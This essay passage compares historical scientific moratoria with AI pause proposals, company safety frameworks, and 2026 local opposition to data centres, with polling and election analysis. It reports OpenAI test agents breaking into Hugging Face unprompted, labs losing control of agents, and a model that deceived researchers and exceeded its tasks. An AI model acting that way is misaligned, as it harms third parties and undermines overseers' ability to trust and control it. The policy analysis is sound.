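Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The pause would have stopped Amodei's own company, but he had a point. The biologists of 1974 knew they needed to work out how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory. In 2023 nobody had a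 comparable plan for AI that they could have carried out in six months.

Other critics thought the letter made AI sound too powerful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the harms of language models, objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language draws attention away from the companies that build and profit from these systems.

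### Who frames the problem

Blue and Hogan think the institute copied the worst features of the 1975 conference. Invited experts decided what the problem was and which solutions to consider, and the public could only react to the result. The pause letter ended with the hope of giving society "a chance to adapt" to AI. Blue and Hogan point out that this is different from a chance to decide what kind of AI to have. Their title echoes Ben Hurlbut, who had made the same criticism of genetics. They also list well-known critics of the industry, including Gebru and Bender, who neither attended the institute's conference nor signed the letter.

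Their other main objection is that many of the organisers and guests in 2017 had a financial interest in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference. In 2000 many of the original organisers had returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and historians to ask whether their model still worked. They concluded that it no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had made self-regulation less credible. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute used the same model for AI, an industry with much more money at stake.

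People with a financial interest in AI don't always favour speed, though. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, yet he signed a letter that could have cost him money.

Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they call the dangers discussed in 2017 speculative and a distraction from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Those harms are real, but AI systems have since carried out a serious cyberattack that nobody had asked for. Blue and Hogan also criticize the 1975 conference for keeping to technical risks and the 2017 conference for going beyond them. Their point is probably that the public should have helped to write the agenda, since it is hard to see what else would have satisfied them.

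The institute argues in its defence that meetings of experts improve everyone's understanding. Max Tegmark, its president, said the pause letter was partly meant to start a public conversation about the risks. This is a reasonable case for experts warning the public, because someone has to and the people closest to a technology often see a danger first. But they can give that warning without also choosing the remedy.

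### Companies write their own rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that made further development depend on safety measures. Its danger levels were loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, a four-step scale much like the P1 to P4 of the recombinant DNA rules. As a model became capable of more harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger safeguards. If these were not ready, it would pause until they were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same.

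The scientists of 1975 also matched containment to risk, but they wrote one set of rules for everyone. Each AI company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can change the policy. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, partly because its leaders saw little use in stopping alone while competitors continued.

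The frameworks have had some effect. Anthropic released a model in May 2025 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. A California law passed that year requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state now enforces commitments that companies once made voluntarily, although the companies still decide most of what those commitments contain.

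### The 2025 superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier asked for a six-month pause, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

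Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, also signed, as did people from well outside the field, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 others added their names, but the chief executives of the leading AI companies did not.

The statement called for a "prohibition" but included conditions for lifting it, so the proposal was really for a moratorium. The conditions closely resemble those the 2015 summit on human gene editing set, and they are as vague. The statement did not specify who would impose the prohibition or how anyone would know that the public had agreed.

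Public support was still an important addition. In 2023 the institute had asked companies and experts to use the pause to write safety rules. Now the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. This answers only part of the criticism Blue and Hogan had published ten months earlier, because a small group still chose the question and the public's part was to say yes or no at the end.

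No government has imposed the prohibition, and companies have continued to work towards more powerful systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and, in a report published on 26 August, promised to isolate and monitor its tests better. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The damage was small, but the break-in became a trigger event because it made a seemingly theoretical danger much easier to believe in. In September, Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of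 the internet. Other AI leaders soon joined his call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

The federal government chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that included internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

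California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices. The suit uses two general laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how the company works, fine it $2,500 for each violation, and make it give up any profits from the practices.

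OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had been open about the incident and had strengthened its safeguards. Amodei's September essay partly supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is shared, since he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Such widespread incidents may be a good reason to regulate all of the companies, but they are a weak defence for any one of them.

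The dispute closely resembles the argument over whether He Jiankui was a lone rogue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If so, outsiders discovered what self-regulation had missed, as journalists had in 1977 and 2018. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

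Berg gave up his 1971 experiment because of the risk to other people. California Attorney General Bonta made a similar argument about OpenAI's tests in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), where he objected to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from them. Berg, however, reached this conclusion about his own work, before anything had gone wrong.

### Two companies hold back

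On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar 2026) reports that in tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

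Cancelling the release was a sacrifice, because OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the company had released three other models that month, so customers still had new models to use, and cancelling a release does not stop a company from training its next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of the work: pretraining, the long and expensive first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls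 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei was ready to extend it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

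Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much the measures would change when dangerous AI arrives. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of results are not independent.

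| Measure | Lifland: median delay | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

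Delaying a training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days because its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The later run should therefore start from a better position. A waiting period for every new model slows progress more because it delays the use of each model to help build the next. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

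These figures depend on a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. They also measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to treat a pause's length as a measure of how much it slows a technology.

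Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the measures. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he raised the 50 to 85. Lifland called the measures a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make the technology safe.

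### Why it is harder for a company to stop

A scientist who joined the 1974 pause risked losing a discovery to a rival, while an AI company that pauses can lose customers, staff and its ability to raise money for the next model. If its rivals use the time to catch up, the pause changes who leads the field without making anyone safer. Anthropic had this problem with its earlier promise to stop.

Investors add to the pressure, although they don't always punish restraint. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is little evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks would cost the company little. A year-long pause would be a much better test. Anthropic and OpenAI are both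 public-benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh the public interest against profit, but the companies still need investors' money.

The biggest difference between AI and recombinant DNA research is that no single funder can make the whole AI industry follow a rule. The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines through its grants, but AI companies raise money from many investors and customers.

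Biologists could sign a joint letter and stop their work, but competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

He hopes competition can also encourage safety. When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, likes this idea but doubts the strategy behind it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, that doing so pushes its rivals to race faster too, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

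This may be why Amodei is asking for laws, whereas many of the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 were trying to avoid them. A law would also bind his competitors. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company and a government with the power to block dangerous training runs and releases. He would also let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Some people suspect Anthropic of seeking regulation that would burden its rivals more than itself. That is possible, but it would be a risky way to gain an advantage, because the rules would also allow regulators to stop Anthropic's own models.

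### The advantages of a small industry

AI should be easier to restrain than biology in one way, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. Thousands of laboratories could splice genes, and a fertility clinic could edit an embryo in secret. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia all attended the White House meeting in September, but a meeting of that size could not have included everyone able to clone a gene in 1975.

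Because there are so few developers, outsiders might be able to check whether each one was keeping its word. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. The companies would then limit the share they use to make AI more capable, and use the rest for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay the most dangerous stage of AI development by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, but it is far longer than the 2 to 3 days that Lifland expects from Anthropic's pretraining delay.

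Some people inside the companies want common limits too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to build models with perplexity below a certain level until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think companies could cheat. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text a little worse but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki noted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

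A small group is vulnerable because each member matters more. A laboratory that broke the 1974 pause would probably have published one paper early, but a leading AI company that ignored a shared limit could soon be ahead of all the others, which would then have little reason to keep to the limit themselves. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so an agreement among American companies could give them a year at most before the Chinese caught up. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, and that the United States will therefore probably need an agreement with China.

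## Public opposition to AI: polls, data-centre moratoria and elections

In 2026, data centres, the large buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems, became the main target of organised opposition to AI in the United States. They use a lot of land, electricity and cooling water, and people can object to one in their town, whereas most have no say in when a company trains its next AI model. Yet American opinion of AI itself hardly changed between spring and summer that year.

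### What people think of AI

More Americans expect AI to harm their country than to help it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted between 16 June and 19 July. In it, 39% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and 35% expected it to be equally both.

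The survey also asked about 13 specific areas. Medical research was the only one where more people expected good effects (57%) than bad ones (16%). Privacy and data security had the worst result, with 6% expecting good effects and 69% bad ones. Respondents were also pessimistic about jobs and children's online safety. On regulation, 68% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, while 8% thought it had done too much.

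Wanting more regulation is different from wanting AI to slow down. In spring 2025, 80% of about 3,000 American adults surveyed by Gallup preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for this policy, so its poll should be treated with some caution. Both questions also made it easy to favour restraint, because few respondents would feel slower AI development as a personal loss.

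Trust in companies was low but rising. In a May 2025 survey for Bentley University, Gallup found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The question covered businesses in general, not AI developers, and the survey took place more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median country was at 34%, and the most common answer overall was to be equally concerned and excited. Later that year, the public relations firm Edelman found that 87% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Reluctance to criticise a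 technology that the Chinese government promotes may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. A forecast of resistance based on American polls may therefore not apply elsewhere.

### What people think of data centres

In the Annenberg survey, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March, the largest change on any AI question in the two surveys. Views of AI's impact and of regulation showed no statistically significant change over the same four months. Adults under 30 were the most opposed (70%), though young people are usually the most open to new technology.

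Other pollsters got very different numbers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has not exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. But in May the consulting firm Milltown Partners found slightly more support than opposition, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

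| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Oppose a local data centre | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | US adult citizens | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | US adults | 71% | About 25% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 US adult citizens | 61% | 14% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time in March, so a change in opinion can't explain the 22-point gap between their results. The answer options probably explain much of it. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, whereas almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Milltown recruited voters from online panels and deliberately included more people from five states with data-centre projects. It also advises leading AI companies, which have an interest in the result.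 The rise that Annenberg measured is more informative than any of these levels, because it comes from one organisation repeating the same question.

Milltown also asked about a moratorium on building new data centres, which 49% supported and 16% opposed. The rest had no view. Since only 34% opposed a data centre near their home, at least 15% of all respondents supported a moratorium without opposing a local data centre. They may want better terms or more time. A pause therefore appeals to more people than a ban would, which may be one reason so many councils have chosen it.

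### Seattle and New Orleans

Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* reports that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's own electricity company, about building five large data centres. In response, the city council voted in mid-2026 for a one-year moratorium. Council members were worried about electricity costs, pollution and noise, among other things, and supporters said the city needed time to develop safeguards.

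This restriction was binding, unlike the pledges that AI companies make. Washington State law lets a city impose such a moratorium for six months, or for a year if it draws up a plan for studying the problem. The city must hold a public hearing within 60 days and can renew the moratorium for six months at a time after further hearings. The law therefore encourages councils to pass temporary moratoria and study the problem in the meantime.

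Seattle did some of that work about a month after the vote, when the council approved higher electricity rates for new data centres. The rates take effect when the moratorium ends, so the council presumably expected companies to build some.

The New Orleans council banned data centres for a year after news broke that MS Solar Grid Data was considering one in the east of the city. As in Cambridge in 1976, a planned building was enough to prompt a moratorium. The council's president, JP Morrell, said data centres would not be permitted until the city had worked out "what the hell a data center is in the law", according to Axios.

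Both halts are moratoria under the definition used here, though headlines called them bans. Neither council was trying to stop AI. A company that cannot build a data centre in Seattle can still train the same model in another state, and Seattle's residents can still use it.

### From city councils to ballots

Other cities in Washington State soon did the same. Pasco imposed a six-month moratorium, Federal Way and Spokane imposed one-year bans, and Tacoma announced that its code already ruled out data centres. By the time Annenberg published its summer survey, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Halts have also spread to Hamilton, Canada, and to Thailand.

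It is hard to say how much data-centre construction this opposition has prevented. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 American projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. The second figure is less useful because a delayed project may still go ahead and a cancelled one may move to another town. Both figures predate the surge in opposition in 2026.

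On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that all but one went against the industry. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Piqua, Urbana and three other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The one result in the industry's favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

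These results probably exaggerate how hostile the whole country is, since a town with no proposed data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were also only advisory. But several of the other measures will be difficult to reverse. Edgewater, Florida, wrote an outright ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

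Congress has not imposed a national halt, although Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025.

### Electricity bills or anger about AI?

Axios describes data centres as "a stand-in for broader anger" about AI. On this account, people are worried about their jobs and their children but can do nothing about the companies, so they attack the only part of the industry they can see. The main evidence is Milltown's poll, in which only 8% of the people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. Pew also found in April 2026 that living near an existing or planned data centre made little difference to people's views.

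The 8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People can reasonably oppose a data centre before it is built near them, and a data centre can raise electricity bills far beyond its neighbourhood. Locations are also changing, as Pew found that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

A rival explanation is that people object to data centres because of their effects on the local electricity supply, water and land. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who cited water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About a fifth were concerned about the local quality of life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the few remaining concerns were about AI itself. Some of these disputes also predate the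 current anger about AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers have been fighting data centres for years.

People don't always know or admit their real reasons for opposing AI, though. In the studies led by Oldemburgo de Mello, people who objected to AI on moral grounds usually gave practical arguments. Someone who dislikes AI may tell a pollster they are worried about data centres' water use because that sounds more reasonable.

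Annenberg's results allow a better test of whether opposition to data centres is mostly a proxy for hostility to AI. If it were, people who use AI often should oppose data centres less, because they have a better opinion of the technology. Among the heaviest users, 29% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at nearly the same rate, 60% and 64% respectively. Opposition to data centres also rose by 12 points while views of AI stayed the same, which is hard to explain if that opposition is mostly about AI.

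Local costs therefore seem to explain the recent rise better. Attitudes to AI may still matter by leaving data centres with few defenders. Only 7% of Gallup's respondents were strongly in favour of one. Among all those in favour, 55% mentioned jobs and few mentioned any benefit from AI. A nuclear plant supplies electricity to the people who live near it, whereas a data centre uses electricity to provide a service that its neighbours could get from a data centre anywhere. They therefore gain as little from having it nearby as European shoppers did from GM soybeans.

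Seattle may eventually provide some evidence. If charging data centres higher rates protects residents from the cost of new ones and opposition falls, the dispute was largely about electricity bills. If residents remain just as angry, the proxy account will look stronger.

### Is it a moral panic?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that much of the anger at AI has no clear target. "AI" can refer to a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a superintelligence that does not exist, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres.

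Luccioni and LaCroix think this vagueness feeds a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term for episodes in which the press exaggerates a small incident, public figures condemn a group as a threat to society's values, and the authorities bring in measures that outlast the fear. The panics he described usually targeted people with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes largely from the executives who sell the technology and is directed at an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own products.

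Luccioni and LaCroix believe this helps the companies in several ways. A warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises how powerful it is. It draws attention away from pollution, working conditions and the use of other people's data. It can also justify expensive rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Protesters who treat AI as a single threatening agent would then strengthen the industry they oppose. Luccioni and LaCroix exempt the campaigns against data centres from this criticism, describing them as a direct response to real harms.

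Arguments about "AI" often confuse different things. A study of AI in cancer screening, for example, is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is safe for a child. But the public seems to make some of these distinctions. Respondents to an Annenberg survey were hopeful about AI's effect on medical research and pessimistic about its effect on privacy, so they were not simply reacting to the word "AI".

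The claim that alarm benefits the companies is harder to accept after 2026. Alarm may have helped them attract investors, but they still lost 40 ballot measures and were sued by California. The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that the danger is at least partly real. Luccioni and LaCroix, like California, blame OpenAI and reject talk of "rogue" agents, but a technology can be dangerous even when a company is at fault for an accident, as with a chemical plant.

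Luccioni and LaCroix also warn that laws will fail if they try to govern "AI" as one kind of technology. The local measures largely avoid this problem. Conneaut's limit is in megawatts and the Wisconsin measure's is in dollars, so officials can check either without defining intelligence. New Orleans did, however, have trouble defining "data center".

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham, whom she had attacked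 as "Data Center Darline".

Whether this changed many votes is less clear. In Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Polls appear to give contradictory answers:

- When a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report.
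- In an NBC poll in October, 3% chose AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.
- In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

The wording of the questions explains most of the difference. Voters can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and people readily agree that something mattered when a pollster suggests it. The exit poll shows that voters cared about data centres, but not that they would have voted differently without them.

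CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for them at least, party loyalty counted for more than opposition to data centres.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees with Hashim. It argues that electricity prices are people's main worry about data centres, so anger about data centres was part of the anger about the cost of living, which did decide votes. It admits that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It explains this by arguing that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. That may be true, but then the issue can't have decided many of those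 contests.

Other evidence that AI mattered in the midterms is weaker. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favouring rapid AI adoption. This would be good evidence only if such records were much less common among Republicans who kept their seats. Campaign groups that favour stricter AI policy targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but many might have lost anyway in such a lopsided election.

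The election results may greatly affect AI policy, even if AI did little to decide them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with many projects. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a data-centre tax exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Opponents of data centres now have the political allies that Harrison found AI protesters lacked in 2023, although a governor who wants to limit data centres may not want to pause AI.

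WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas about how companies test and monitor their models. Hashim expects a law in the first months of 2027 that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks President Trump might sign it, but this is a guess, and Trump had chosen voluntary measures two months earlier.

### Opposing AI and using it

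More than a billion people use AI. In the Annenberg survey, 59% of Americans had used it at least a few times in the past month, and 21% had not used it at all. Many people must therefore be using a technology they expect to harm their country.

People who use AI can still have sincere and deeply held objections to it. They may use a chatbot at work because their employer expects it, or find it useful and still want stricter rules. Regular users are less negative about AI, even after researchers account for age, party, education and other differences. This doesn't prove that use will change opponents' minds, because people who already liked AI may simply use it more.

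Widespread use of AI shows how little people have given up so far by opposing it. A town that bans data centres may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use chatbots. Unlike the couples who wanted IVF, AI users have not yet had a reason to fight a halt.

That could change if the halts spread. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If companies had to raise prices or limit AI use as a result, voters would have to weigh the local drawbacks of data centres against something they use every week. But companies may find other sites first. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) quotes analysts who still expected strong spending on AI in 2027.

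## What recurred, what differs, and what follows for AI

Opponents of data centres have won dozens of local votes, while the companies that train AI have mostly carried on. Both outcomes have precedents, but in different biological disputes. Recombinant DNA and GM food each have two rows in the table below because the outcome depended on who decided. AI development and data centres have separate rows because different people object to them.

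| Case | Who objected, and why | Trigger | Who imposed a halt | Did it hold? | Who stood to gain | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, scientists' pause | Biologists, over escaping microbes | A planned tumour-virus experiment | The scientists | Yes, for seven months | Researchers, later drug companies | Safety rules, then evidence of low risk |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | The mayor, residents and some scientists, over safety and who decides | News of a planned laboratory | City council | Yes, for about seven months | Universities | A citizens' board and a local law |
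| IVF | Churches and ethicists, over embryos and harm to the child | Reports of fertilisation outside the body | US government, for federal money only | Yes for grants, but private clinics carried on | Infertile couples, clinics | Healthy births, though some still object to destroying embryos |
| Human reproductive cloning | Nearly everyone, over dignity and safety | Dolly the sheep | National governments | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Very few people | Not over |
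| GM food, Europe | Shoppers and environmental groups, over safety and corporate power | BSE, unlabelled soybeans and Dolly | Five governments, and supermarkets | Yes, until 2004 | Seed companies, farmers | New rules ended the halt but not the opposition |
| GM food, United States | Environmental groups, over safety | StarLink maize in taco shells | Nobody | No halt | Seed companies, farmers | Never led to wide restrictions |
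| Embryo selection | Doctors' groups, over accuracy; others, over eugenics | Companies selling and advertising it | Britain's regulator; nobody in the US | Some British couples found a way round it | Parents, start-ups | Not over |
| Heritable editing | Scientists first, over safety and designer babies | Embryo experiments in 2015, edited babies in 2018 | Scientists, then governments | One known offender | A few couples, start-ups | Not over |
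| AI development | AI researchers, campaigners and some executives, over misuse and loss of control | GPT-4, then the Hugging Face break-in | Single companies, for weeks | The 2023 pause never began; Anthropic's delay runs to January | Users, companies, investors, governments | Not over |
| Data centres | Residents, over bills, water and noise | Planned buildings | Towns, counties and two states | Mostly, but companies can build elsewhere | AI companies, few neighbours | Not over |

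### Do experts pause first?

Scientists called the first halts over recombinant DNA and embryo editing, and AI researchers asked for one in 2023, which makes three of the ten cases. Governments acted first on cloning, campaigners on GM food in Europe, and residents on data centres. The doctors who developed IVF and the companies that sell embryo selection never paused.

The three supporting cases are also closely related, because both later groups were following the example of the biologists of 1974. This looks more like one famous success that others tried to repeat than a general habit of experts.

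Whoever calls a halt more often defines the problem as one of safety. Even President Clinton's commission on cloning could agree only that cloning a child would be unsafe. Vermeer quotes Bonham's observation that ethics may need to drive a moratorium, but that safety questions often become a way to sidestep problems that seem intractable. Vermeer also thinks the narrow scope of the recombinant DNA debate helped it succeed, because scientists could agree on technical risks.

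A safety rule is probably easier to agree on, but it seems to leave the other objections unanswered, and people raise them again later. Religious leaders raised such objections again over human genetic engineering five years after Asilomar. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness, since it is based on the assumption that companies will keep building more powerful AI.

### When governments step in

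Cambridge's council, five European governments and hundreds of American towns and counties all acted after people outside the industry objected. Each already had a legal power it could use, such as issuing building permits or voting on crop approvals, and each had little to lose because most of the benefits went elsewhere.

American GM food and embryo selection are counterexamples. So is AI development, because most Americans want more regulation but the federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments.

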